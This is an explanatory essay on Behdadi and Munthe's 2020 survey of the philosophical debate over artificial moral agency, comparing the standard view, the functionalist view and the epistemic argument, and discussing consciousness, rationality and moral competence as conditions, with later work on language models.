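# Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe's survey of the debate on artificial moral agency

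## What the survey asks and how it sorts the answers

Artificial moral agency is the idea that a machine or computer program could be a moral agent, something that can do right or wrong and may be a candidate for responsibility for what it does. Philosophers, computer scientists and engineers have discussed the idea for decades, and they disagree about what a machine would need to qualify. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) survey this debate in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. They conclude that it is conceptually confused and has little practical use, and they suggest that philosophers ask instead how human practices should include machines.

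The journal *Minds and Machines* received the paper in December 2019 and accepted it in May 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. The paper's examples of capable machines are the Go-playing program AlphaGo, stock-trading systems and clinical decision systems. Five of its nine sections present and assess other authors' arguments. Unlike a systematic review, the paper does not describe a search procedure or a rule for choosing works, so its account of the field depends on Behdadi and Munthe's judgment of which texts are central.

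Christian Munthe is professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg and works on ethical and policy questions about health, science and technology. Dorna Behdadi, now a postdoctoral fellow at Umeå University, has a background in zoology and philosophy. The survey became Paper I of Behdadi's doctoral thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, which covers both animals and machines. Behdadi defended it in Gothenburg in January 2024. The thesis presents moral agency as the competence to take part in moral responsibility practices, such as praising and blaming. In Paper II, *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* (2021), Behdadi contrasts this approach with a capacity-focused one, on which an entity is a moral agent if it has certain inner features, typically conscious reflection and deliberation. Most of the literature in the 2020 survey focuses on capacities of that kind,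 so Paper I provides background for the rest of the thesis. In 2020 Behdadi and Munthe thought that the discussion could go on without the term "moral agent", but the thesis keeps the term and gives a new account of it.

### The basic terms

The debate depends on the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. An adult who breaks a promise for no good reason has done something wrong, and other people may blame the adult for it, so the adult is a moral agent. An infant who scratches someone's face has caused pain but done nothing wrong. The infant is still a moral patient, because other people can wrong it, for instance by neglecting it. On the usual view, a dog is also a patient but not an agent. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives simple animals as the clear case of this, since they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. A thermostat is neither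 a patient nor an agent.

Being an agent requires less than being a moral agent. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma points out that people and dogs perform acts, while a tree growing leaves does not, and that of the three only people can deliberate about reasons. A dog performs an act when it fetches a stick, but whether it could do so wrongly is a separate question.

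Philosophers also disagree about how moral agents and moral patients are related. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) lists five possible relations between the two groups, from no overlap to complete identity. The list comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, the survey's main examples of functionalists. The common view seems to be that every moral agent is also a moral patient, though Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an exception. This could matter a great deal for machines, because on the common view, calling a robot a moral agent implies that people can wrong it. Behdadi and Munthe assume no such link and leave the question of whether machines can be moral patients until the end of their paper.

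Behdadi and Munthe are also cautious about responsibility. They define a moral agent as something that can do wrong and may "possibly" be considered responsible for doing so. Himma, by contrast, holds that moral agency involves being accountable for one's behaviour. So for Himma, calling a care robot a moral agent implies that it is accountable for what it does, while the survey's definition leaves this open. Semler finds eight distinct things that philosophers have meant by "moral agent", including having moral obligations, acting competently in moral matters and being answerable to others.

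The term "phenomenal consciousness" comes up throughout the survey and means subjective experience. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, an entity has it if there is something it is like to be that entity. There is something it is like for an adult to have a toothache, and presumably for an infant to be hungry or a dog to be hurt. Hardly anyone thinks there is something it is like to be a thermostat. According to Behdadi and Munthe, most participants in the debate assume that humans and many animals have phenomenal consciousness and that machines lack it.

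An intentional state is a state that is about something. The adult's belief that the bus is late is about the bus, and the dog's desire for its dinner is about the dinner. The word "intentional" here has little to do with doing things on purpose, since an intention is only one kind of intentional state. Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat's setting is about the temperature in the way that a belief is about something. It also seems possible to have an intentional state without phenomenal consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although believing it doesn't feel like anything at that moment. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could have beliefs and desires of some sort without feeling anything.

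### The question and its urgency

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has mostly been about what conditions, if any, are necessary and sufficient for an artificial entity to count as a moral agent. They use "artificial entity", "machine", "computer" and "robot" interchangeably, and these terms also cover programs without a body.

Asking what moral agency requires gives defenders of artificial moral agency more to prove than critics. A critic needs to show only that machines lack one necessary condition. If phenomenal consciousness is necessary, for example, then a machine without it is not a moral agent, however well it behaves. A defender must either show that the condition is not necessary, or find a set of conditions that are together sufficient and show that some machine could meet them all. Critics and defenders may therefore disagree about what moral agency requires or about what machines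 are like.

Behdadi and Munthe write that artificial moral agency at first interested philosophers mainly as a place to apply their theories, and gave computer scientists and engineers a forum for philosophical reflection. They suspect this is why the leading figures in general work on moral responsibility are mostly absent from the literature on machines. In the two decades before 2020, they write, the discussion became more practical as developers put increasingly autonomous systems to use in transport, surveillance, healthcare, finance, law, public administration, the sex industry, science, art and above all the military. The more such machines can regulate themselves and act independently, the more pressing it becomes to decide how far people should view and treat them as moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe cite only the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on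 AI for this shift, so it is better read as their impression of the field than as a documented history. It does fit with Johnson's (2006) finding, in *Computer systems*, that the debate was scattered over a "patchwork of literature" and concerned largely with what computers might one day be able to do.

Behdadi and Munthe describe the decision about how to view and treat machines as urgent, but the dominant question in the debate is what a machine would have to be like to be a moral agent. Their criticism of the debate starts from this gap. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system needs to know who should answer for the system's errors, and it is not obvious that the hospital could learn this from a list of necessary and sufficient conditions for moral agency.

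### The scheme

Behdadi and Munthe organise the answers by two rival conceptions of moral agency, two arguments that cut across them, and four conditions, comparing what various writers hold about each condition.

| Part of the scheme | Entry | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Rival conceptions | Standard view | Moral agency needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. |
| | Functionalist view | Suitable observable behaviour and reactions are enough. |
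| Cross-cutting arguments | Epistemic argument | We should treat whatever shows the usual outward signs of the required mental states as if it had them. |
| | Independence argument | A designed thing is not the true source of what it does, and so is not a moral agent. |
| Conditions | Consciousness | Must a moral agent have subjective experience? |
| | Rationality and moral competence | Must it act on reasons, and must it also grasp moral considerations? |
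| | Free will and autonomy | Must it be the origin of its own actions? |
| | Responsibility | How does being a moral agent relate to being responsible? |

Behdadi and Munthe include rationality in the standard view, though they admit that few of its defenders in this debate mention it explicitly. They infer it from what those defenders say about making decisions. Responsibility is also among the conditions, although they say nobody in the debate has explicitly proposed it as a criterion of moral agency. Many arguments on both sides nevertheless assume some particular connection between responsibility and moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe also caution that they use "functionalist" only for a view of moral agency, not for the general theory of mind called functionalism, which identifies mental states by the role they play.

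Behdadi and Munthe say that the debate starts from the assumption that the standard and functionalist views are incompatible and lead to different conclusions about machines. They immediately add that there may be reason to doubt how far the two views conflict.

### Other ways to divide the field

Johnson, whom the survey treats as a main defender of the standard view, had sorted the literature differently. She starts from what she calls the traditional account, on which an action must arise from the agent's own mental states. Someone who thinks that computers can be moral agents can either attack this account and replace it, or accept it and argue that computers meet its conditions. Johnson thinks that much of the scholarship does one or the other, and she mentions James Fetzer and Bernd Carsten Stahl as authors who explore whether a computer's states could count as mental states. Floridi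 and Sanders, who reject the requirement of consciousness, belong with those who attack the account.

This division separates disputes about the concept of moral agency from disputes about machines. Two people can agree on what a moral agent is and still disagree about whether anything inside a computer is a belief, and a better theory of agency will not settle that disagreement. Someone can also hold the standard view without ruling out moral agency in machines, although the survey's labels "standard" and "functionalist" are easily read as "against machines" and "for machines". Himma, for example, thinks it reasonable to suppose that the capacities needed for moral agency all presuppose consciousness, which sounds like the standard view, but as Behdadi and Munthe note, Himma also holds that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious.

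Johnson's division also leaves out critics, because it sorts only people who argue in favour of machines. It therefore doesn't separate those who object that computers have no mental states from those who object that computers are products of design. The epistemic argument, which keeps the account of agency but changes what people should accept as evidence, doesn't fit naturally either. Johnson thinks the usual framing forces people to say either that computers are moral agents or that they have no moral character at all. Neither her division nor the survey's scheme captures this complaint, and the table above has no row for her own view, that computers are moral entities but not moral agents.

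Writers on machine ethics, the field that asks what moral capacities machines can and should have, often begin instead by ranking types of agent. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor proposed an influential ranking with four levels. The lowest, the ethical impact agent, matters morally through its effects, and Müller gives robot jockeys as an example. An implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot, has moral concerns built into its design. An explicit ethical agent works with moral considerations directly, for instance by using formal methods to estimate utility. The highest, the full ethical agent, can make ethical judgments and reasonably justify them, as an average adult can.

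A ranking like this suits engineers, because it describes machines that someone could build without first settling whether a machine can be conscious or free. It also shows that a device can matter morally in several ways without being a full agent, which a yes-or-no question obscures. But it applies the word "agent" very broadly. A thermostat that keeps a nursery warm has good effects on a child and would seem to qualify for the lowest level, though nobody would say that it had acted rightly. Müller observes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a similarly undemanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of rights and responsibility do not arise. Everything that the standard and functionalist camps argue about concerns the top level, and the ranking does not help to settle it.

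Semler's more recent division covers both Johnson's distinction and Moor's. Separatist authors, such as Moor, use "artificial moral agent" for something other than a moral agent in the philosophers' sense. Revisionists, such as Floridi and Sanders, change the definition of moral agency so that machines can meet it. Accommodating authors keep the traditional concept and ask whether machines satisfy it. Unlike Johnson's distinction, this division also covers the critics, and it identifies authors who share little besides the term. But the accommodating group, which Semler considers the most common, is very mixed. It includes Johnson, who says that computers can never be moral agents, and Christian List, who argues that suitably organised AI systems could meet the same conditions as group agents. Among those who say no, some think that machines lack sentience, others that they lack emotions,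 understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Telling these authors apart requires going through the conditions one at a time, as Behdadi and Munthe do.

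## Three positions: inner states, observable function, and treating machines as if

An example from Johnson helps to compare the positions. Someone releases a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm. The program reports to its user and learns which way of breaking in works best on each kind of machine. After a while neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it does this. Supporters of the standard view ask whether the program has the right inner states, while functionalists ask how it behaves. People who accept the epistemic argument also look at behaviour, but as a sign of inner states.

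### The standard view

Johnson starts from the difference between action and mere behaviour. A sneeze has causes, but the person sneezing has no reason for it. If someone slams a door in anger, we can explain it by what they believed and wanted. Johnson holds that moral agency requires behaviour that can be explained by reasons. She also thinks that almost all moral theories presume that people can choose how to behave. Even utilitarians urge people to choose their acts by a utilitarian principle.

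From an account that she had written with a colleague, she takes five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action:

1. The agent has an internal state consisting of desires, beliefs and other mental states, one of which must be an "intending to act". Together they give the agent a reason for acting.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
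4. The outward event has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. The worm program alters other computers, its internal states cause it to do so, and the alterations harm people. Her case rests on the first condition, which she argues computers fail because they have no mental states. Even if someone could construe their states as mental, she argues, none would be an intending to act, because that comes from the agent's freedom.

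Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, both want her to stop, and both see a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack does not. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, something else must explain the difference, and Johnson says only John formed an intending to act.

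This makes her argument harder to answer than the bare claim that computers have no minds. An engineer could call the program's stored data about a target a belief, and its measure of success a desire. Johnson could accept both descriptions and still deny that the program acts, because it never freely decides to go ahead. The program's learning does not change her mind, since "it learns as it was programmed to learn". But the program must also have some state that determines which computer it attacks next, and this state serves much of the same function as John's intending. To exclude it, Johnson must claim that John's intending is free in a way that the program's state is not. This is the most important step in her argument and the least explained, since she admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious".

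Behdadi and Munthe condense Johnson's five conditions to four by merging the last two into one, that the event has an effect of moral importance. They then set this condition aside as irrelevant to the debate, which does little harm to Johnson's argument, since she agrees that computers can affect moral patients. Their treatment of the internal state is less accurate. They describe it as desires, beliefs and other intentional states that together make up a reason to act, and add the gloss "rationality and consciousness". They leave out the intending to act, which Johnson calls "critically important", and add consciousness, which is not among her five conditions. Someone who knew only the survey might wrongly expect proof of machine consciousness to answer her argument. A conscious machine that did not choose freely would still fail her first condition.

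Johnson also advocates the standard view less than the survey suggests. She says she wants to use the traditional conception of moral agency, not to demonstrate its place in moral philosophy. Her paper therefore gives critics of that conception little reason to adopt it.

### The functionalist view

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, the features that an observer takes into account, each with a range of possible values. A mechanic may describe a car by the state of its engine and bodywork, while an insurer may describe the same car at a different level, by its running costs and market value. One level is lower than another if it includes all the other's observables and some more. People can compare levels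 by how informative they are or how well they explain the data, so some descriptions are better than others.

At a given level, Floridi and Sanders look for three things:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change its "transition rules", the rules by which its state changes.

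Their example of a learning system is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each of some 300 boxes stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it. If the game is a draw, the operator duplicates the beads that were picked, and after a win quadruples them. After enough games Menace no longer loses. Whether it is an agent depends on how much the observer can see. The last two rows of the table apply the same reasoning to Johnson's worm program.

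| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menace: a single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Menace: a long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace: the games, the beads and the rules for moving them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worm program: its attacks over several weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worm program: the attacks, the code and all stored data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

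Someone who watches Menace play many games sees its way of playing change, but someone who can also see the beads finds that only their number changes and the rules stay the same. Similarly, a security analyst who sees only the worm program's attacks would find that it adapts, while its designer, who can see the code and stored data, would see a fixed procedure updating a record.

The argument for using observables is that nobody has direct access to another's mental states. Floridi and Sanders imagine an observer watching two entities, H and W, in a hospital. Both respond to new information, make their own decisions and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other a machine, but the observer cannot tell which is which from what they do. If the observer counts the human as a moral agent on this evidence, it seems arbitrary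 not to count the machine.

An opponent can reply that the observer has left out the features that matter. Johnson accepts that people describe computers at different levels, but argues that levels separating a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to moral agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, distinguish the user's level from the designer's, and argue that a program controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent at the designer's level. The disagreement is about which level to choose, and the three criteria do not settle that. Neither reply shows that the functionalist has made a mistake at the chosen level.

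Meeting the criteria also doesn't make something a moral agent. Menace is an agent to someone who watches a series of games, but it does nothing good or evil by winning them. Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can act for good or evil. They use a threshold to sort good agents from evil ones. People choose a function *f* of the observables and a tolerance *t*, and an action respects the threshold if *f* ≤ *t*. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly, and *t* the percentage its users will accept.

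To a security analyst, then, the worm program is an agent, and because it harms people it is also a moral agent. If the function *f* is the number of computers it damages without their owners' consent, and the tolerance *t* is zero, its first successful attack makes it evil. Suppose that a company uses a program with the same ability to learn to find and repair weak points in its own computers. This program also meets the three criteria, but it stays within the tolerance and is good. The moral difference between the two programs comes entirely from the function and the tolerance, which people have to choose by their own ethical judgment. The theory can therefore classify a program as evil by a given standard, but it cannot determine which standard people should adopt. Floridi and Sanders treat whether anyone may blame the program as a separate question.

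Behdadi and Munthe present interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as conditions for moral agency, but Floridi and Sanders call them "guidelines for agenthood" in the abstract of their 2004 paper. The survey leaves out Floridi and Sanders's threshold for moral agency, the capacity for good or evil. Without it, Menace would be a moral agent, and the functionalist view looks like a claim that learning software is moral by nature. Behdadi and Munthe could answer that they also ignore moral effects in Johnson's list. But for Johnson such effects are a minor addition to demanding requirements about the mind, whereas for Floridi and Sanders the capacity for good or evil is all that separates a moral agent from any other agent.

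The survey also renames autonomy "independence". Behdadi and Munthe explain that engineers often call a machine "autonomous" if it works without direct human control, while philosophers usually mean much more by the word. The new term avoids this confusion but may cause another, because the "independence argument" is about a machine's origin in human design. The worm program, for example, can change its state without a stimulus even if everything it does traces back to its designer.

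### The epistemic argument

In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, Johansson (2010) proposes that people judge whether robots are moral agents by the same criteria they use for humans. With humans, they consider a person's behavior and stated reasons to find out whether the person understood the situation. Johansson thinks they should do the same with robots, using a moral Turing test, a version of Alan Turing's imitation game that concerns moral judgments.

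In support, Johansson argues that it is impossible to decide who really understands a moral situation, and imagines two cases, one in which a human mind is transferred into a computer and another in which aliens turn out to be robots. The alien case seems more useful, since a transferred human mind is presumably already a moral agent. If people had argued with the aliens and made agreements with them for years, it would be odd to stop treating them as moral agents after learning that they were robots.

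Behdadi and Munthe describe the proposal in terms of mental states (beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness). Their account of Johansson is not quite consistent, because here they say consciousness is only "maybe" required, but later they list Johansson among writers who have argued that it is essential. Johansson's abstract concerns understanding, and it moves from moral agency to responsibility without the distinction Behdadi and Munthe draw between them.

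In a note they distinguish three ways to read the proposal:

- Consciousness is something distinct from its outward signs, but in practice people need to attend only to the signs.
- Consciousness is nothing more than the signs.
- Johansson takes no position on what consciousness is and makes only the practical recommendation.

Behdadi and Munthe prefer the last reading because it is the least controversial. It also keeps the epistemic argument distinct from functionalism. If consciousness were nothing more than its outward signs, requiring consciousness would mean requiring suitable behaviour, and the two camps would differ only in vocabulary.

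Floridi and Sanders argue that the concept of moral agency need not include mental states, since people ascribe moral agency on the basis of behaviour anyway. Behdadi and Munthe reply that the epistemic argument accepts the same facts without redefining the concept. People can continue to believe that moral agency requires consciousness while judging it by behaviour, so dropping the requirement would have no practical benefit.

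That reply works only if both sides look for the same behaviour. The worm program meets the functionalist criteria at the analyst's level, but it cannot explain or defend its choices and would fail a moral Turing test. Floridi and Sanders also want to count animals and organisations as moral agents, and a dog would fail the test too. Their redefinition therefore counts many things as moral agents that the epistemic argument leaves out. Behdadi and Munthe have a good answer to a functionalist who wants to include only machines that behave like adult humans, but Floridi and Sanders want to include much more.

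Johnson had already rejected "as if" talk in 2006. She argues that speaking of a computer's states as if they were mental stretches the word "mental" into a metaphor and blurs the idea of moral agency. Defenders of machine moral agency, she says, need to show that computers are a form of moral thought and do not merely represent it. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that consciousness is nothing more than its signs, but it doesn't apply to a purely practical recommendation about how to treat machines. A court that presumes a defendant innocent is deciding how to treat someone while the facts are uncertain, without changing the meaning of "innocent". Johansson can likewise recommend treating machines as if they had mental states without changing the meaning of "mental".

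Another weakness of the practical recommendation is that it assumes signs of understanding are as reliable in machines as in people. People can trust each other's signs partly because they have similar brains and upbringings, but a developer may have trained a machine to produce exactly those signs. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, points out that large language models often construct their explanations after the decision, and that an explanation may not reflect the process behind the answer. People rationalise too, so this does not settle the matter, but it makes a model's stated reasons weaker evidence of understanding than Johansson's test needs. Bohn, however, defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply in 2025.

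### Reasons without consciousness

Thomas Powers, who had worked out the five conditions with Johnson, later came to a different conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he argues that some computers could in principle be moral agents under a fairly traditional account of action. On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Those reasons consist of intentional states, which must cause its actions.

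Powers imagines a computer that kills a man called Jones. It has a representation of where Jones is, another that Jones is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force. If these states cause the killing in the normal running of the program, and they are the computer's own, the computer is a candidate for moral agency. If an electrical surge flips the relevant switches, Jones still dies, but the computer is not a candidate. An observer who sees only the killing might be unable to tell the two cases apart, so for Powers outward behaviour is not enough. He also thinks the computer's reasons have to be real, so he rejects simply adopting the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

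The hard part is to show that the intentional states are the computer's own. Powers thinks every designed object is about something in a weak sense, as the shape of a shovel's handle reflects its designer's idea of the human hand. This is "external" intentionality, and moral agency needs the "internal" kind. He says he can think of no evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, and that humans have only words and other outward signs by which to judge one another's minds. Johansson relies on much the same point about other minds, but uses it to recommend how to treat robots. Powers needs the states to exist, and a lack of evidence against them does not show that they do, any more than it would for a thermostat.

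He does not require consciousness, and notes that a book can have content without being conscious. But the book's content comes from its author and readers, so the example shows only that *external* intentionality can exist without consciousness. The example of a sleeper who still believes that Paris is in France supports him better, though a critic could say that the sleeper has this belief only because he or she is awake at other times.

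Even if Powers is wrong about computers, his position shows that the conditions in Behdadi and Munthe's standard view can be separated. He requires real reasons but not consciousness, while Johnson puts most weight on freedom, and a machine could meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Powers also thinks machines could be moral agents without being moral patients, since nothing in his account of acting for reasons implies that anyone could wrong them.

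### The criteria and language models

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for basic agency. Their use of these criteria is closer to the 2004 abstract than the survey's is. They find that a bacterium qualifies because it constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that current AI systems, including ChatGPT, do not qualify because they pursue objectives that developers set in advance and cannot learn from experience in real time.

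Floridi and Sanders would let Menace, a set of matchboxes, qualify, so the same three words cannot mean the same thing in both papers. Formosa and colleagues do not fix a level of abstraction, and they add that an agent must have its own aims and an embodied engagement with its environment. A user who corrects a chatbot and sees its later answers improve is like someone watching Menace play a series of games, and could reasonably call the chatbot adaptive, but an engineer who sees that the model's parameters stay fixed throughout the conversation could reasonably disagree. The verdict on ChatGPT depends heavily on requirements that a functionalist would not accept. Formosa and colleagues still leave room for a limited form of moral agency without consciousness in future machines.

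Like the functionalists, Brophy focuses on behaviour, but he assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks when they behave well enough for people to use them in morally important work. His standard is whether a system reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. He breaks this down into ten criteria, including moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted moral principles and norms), sensitivity to context, and corrigibility (openness to correction). His test case is a self-driving public bus, and he gives ChatGPT-4o's answers to the bus's dilemmas as a demonstration. Moral concordance resembles Floridi and Sanders's threshold because both compare observable behaviour with a standard set by people, but Brophy regards a system that meets it as only a good stand-in for a moral agent. He concedes that several criteria are hard to measure outside controlled settings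 and that current tools cannot guarantee that a system meets them.

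## Where the positions part: consciousness, rationality and free will

### Consciousness

A care robot might rush while lifting a patient and drop them, then report the accident, state that rushing was wrong and lift more slowly from then on, all without feeling anything. Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments in the literature for denying that such a machine is a moral agent. One is that moral judgment requires compassion, moral emotions and a conscious grasp of values, none of which the robot has. The other is that praise and blame make sense only if their target can feel them. Himma holds that censure is a rational response only to beings capable of states like shame, so it would not be rational to blame the robot.

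Behdadi and Munthe respond to the argument from blame by pointing out that something might be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. They cite Himma among those who think that responsibility may require consciousness but moral agency does not. But in the conference abstract of his paper, Himma ties moral agency to accountability and says that people can sensibly attribute accountability only to conscious beings.

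Functionalists reply to both arguments with their point about other minds: people can judge one another's feelings only by outward signs, so moral agency consists in those signs. But the signs by which people detect something are separate from the thing itself, just as the rash by which doctors recognise measles is not the disease. Behdadi and Munthe recognise this, and think functionalists need a further reason to redefine moral agency. One reason some authors give is that machines could make better moral decisions than people in war or healthcare, and we can benefit fully only if we count them as moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe answer that treating machines as if they were moral agents would be enough.

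Behdadi and Munthe then add a precautionary argument that it is better to wrongly count a machine as a moral agent than to wrongly exclude one. Similar arguments appear in debates about animals. Someone unsure whether lobsters feel pain has a good reason not to boil them alive, because a mistake would be terrible for the lobster. But the lobster matters here as a moral patient. A wrongly excluded moral agent only escapes blame and misses credit, which is a much smaller loss. The argument is stronger if the excluded agent is also a moral patient whom people are mistreating, but Behdadi and Munthe decline to assume that moral agents are also patients.

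Wrongly counting a machine as a moral agent can also do harm. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that attributing moral agency to algorithms lets the people behind them escape responsibility and so encourages reckless design. If the hospital records that the care robot did wrong and has it retrained, the manufacturer that saved money on its sensors may never have to answer for the fall. Locking the robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because it values nothing that a cell could take away. People could in principle avoid this harm by blaming both the robot and its manufacturer. Still, wrongly including a machine and wrongly excluding one both carry risks, and a rule of erring towards inclusion has to be supported by comparing them. The survey doesn't compare them, although its closing pages list a machine's possible harm to others among the things to consider.

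Véliz also gives the fullest recent defence of the requirement itself, in terms of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human but without any experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but feel nothing. If a woman asked it to stop stepping on her foot because it hurt, the zombie would move, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. An agent must have felt some pain, but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Sentience is not sufficient either, because psychopaths can feel pain, and Véliz suggests that they may lack the moral emotions that agency also requires.

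Véliz wrote that an algorithm can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons. This part of the case is dated, since people now change what a language model does by arguing with it in ordinary language. Véliz could answer that the model still doesn't respond to the reasons as reasons, but the argument would then rest on the claim that nobody can understand what is bad about pain without having felt any, rather than on any difference in behaviour.

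Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes this claim. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation, and asks why its lack of feeling should stop people from holding it responsible. People judge that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like, so their own experience does not seem to explain the judgment. Véliz's side can reply that people have at least felt *something*, and that this lets them extend the idea of suffering to an octopus. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the proposal partly speculative, and settles for shifting the burden of proof to those who require consciousness. Semler's argument supports Behdadi and Munthe's verdict that the basis for the requirement is "increasingly questionable",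 but it doesn't show that the requirement is false.

The care robot feels nothing by stipulation. Behdadi and Munthe complain that most participants in the debate assume the same of all machines, however advanced, and seldom argue for it. Their complaint is fair, but one of their reasons for doubting the assumption is odd. They call it especially vulnerable because machines could have many of the features, such as rationality, that lead people to require consciousness for moral agency. But they also argue that those features involve no feeling. If so, finding them in a machine is poor evidence that it feels anything. Véliz does argue for the assumption, though tentatively. She suggests that because human feeling involves a pounding heart, sweat and goose bumps, perhaps only beings with biological bodies can be sentient.

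### Rationality and moral competence

A rational agent forms goals, gathers facts, weighs them and acts on the result. According to Behdadi and Munthe, these capacities are dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. For example, a doctor's belief that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy could consist in tendencies such as asking whether the patient is pregnant and choosing another drug if she is. A clinical decision system can have the same tendencies. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that such systems, as well as AlphaGo and stock-trading programs, seem able to meet a rationality requirement within their own domains.

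This reasoning combines a safe claim with a contested one. The safe claim is that beliefs and desires need not involve any feeling. Semler goes through the main theories of belief and finds that none of them requires consciousness:

- **Representationalism:** a belief is an internal representation of how things are.
- **Functionalism about the mind:** a belief is a state with the right causal links to perception, behaviour and other mental states.
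- **Interpretationism:** to have beliefs is to behave in suitable patterns.

Desires are harder, but Semler finds that only theories based on pleasure tie them explicitly to feeling.

The contested claim is that rationality requires "merely an adequate stimulus and response pattern". Of the three theories, only interpretationism comes close to this. A machine could in principle look up its moves in a table that lists AlphaGo's move for every possible position in Go. It would have the same dispositions as AlphaGo, but it would not weigh anything or represent who was winning. Representationalists would deny that it had beliefs about the game, and so would most functionalists about the mind. AlphaGo might pass their tests, since it evaluates positions and searches ahead, but finding out requires looking inside the program. So accepting the dispositional reading means taking a side in the philosophy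 of mind, even though the survey sets general theories of mind aside when it defines functionalism.

Reading beliefs and desires as dispositions also does not answer Johnson's demand for an intending to act. When Behdadi and Munthe quote her first condition here, they omit the sentence that requires this. Even on that reading, she would still ask whether the machine chose freely.

A program can play Go rationally without having any idea of right and wrong, so some authors also require moral competence. For Himma, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in clear cases. According to the abstract, knowing right from wrong requires moral concepts such as "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people. The agent must also notice which facts make a rule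 apply, for example that firing a loaded gun at someone's head falls under the rule against harm. An examiner could test much of this by giving a machine cases to judge, but would find it harder to test whether the machine has the concept of wrongness or only uses the word correctly.

According to the survey, Michael and Susan Anderson avoid this difficulty by requiring only that a machine do what is morally correct and cite an acceptable principle for it. Behdadi and Munthe call the proposal radical. They think richer forms of moral competence could be dispositions too, and that a machine might acquire them much as a child does, by learning from people's judgments.

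In a discussion of autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a robot could make moral decisions as good as a human's, or better, but not for the right reasons. They say it could never have consciousness, practical wisdom or the intuitions needed for wide reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they fit together. Behdadi and Munthe reply that denying robots practical wisdom and reflective equilibrium begs the question unless the denial has independent support.

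Purves and colleagues did offer some support. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post on their paper, sets out their argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete set of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that seems wrong to us. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus's view that a list of instructions cannot replace tacit knowledge. The survey omits the argument about codes. It discusses Dreyfus separately, misciting him as two authors, "Dreyfus and Hubert", and replies that machines could emulate intuition as well.

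The first premise is the weak point. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that a machine can infer its own principles from many sample cases, without a programmer writing them out. Language models learn largely from examples. Some developers also train them on written principles, but these are general guidance that the model has to apply to cases, not a complete moral code. So the charge of begging the question is largely right, but it needed this argument against the first premise.

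The survey is less accurate in listing Purves and colleagues among those who defend consciousness as essential to moral agency. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they remain agnostic about what moral judgment requires and mention consciousness as one possibility. Semler also notes that they do not claim consciousness is necessary for moral judgment.

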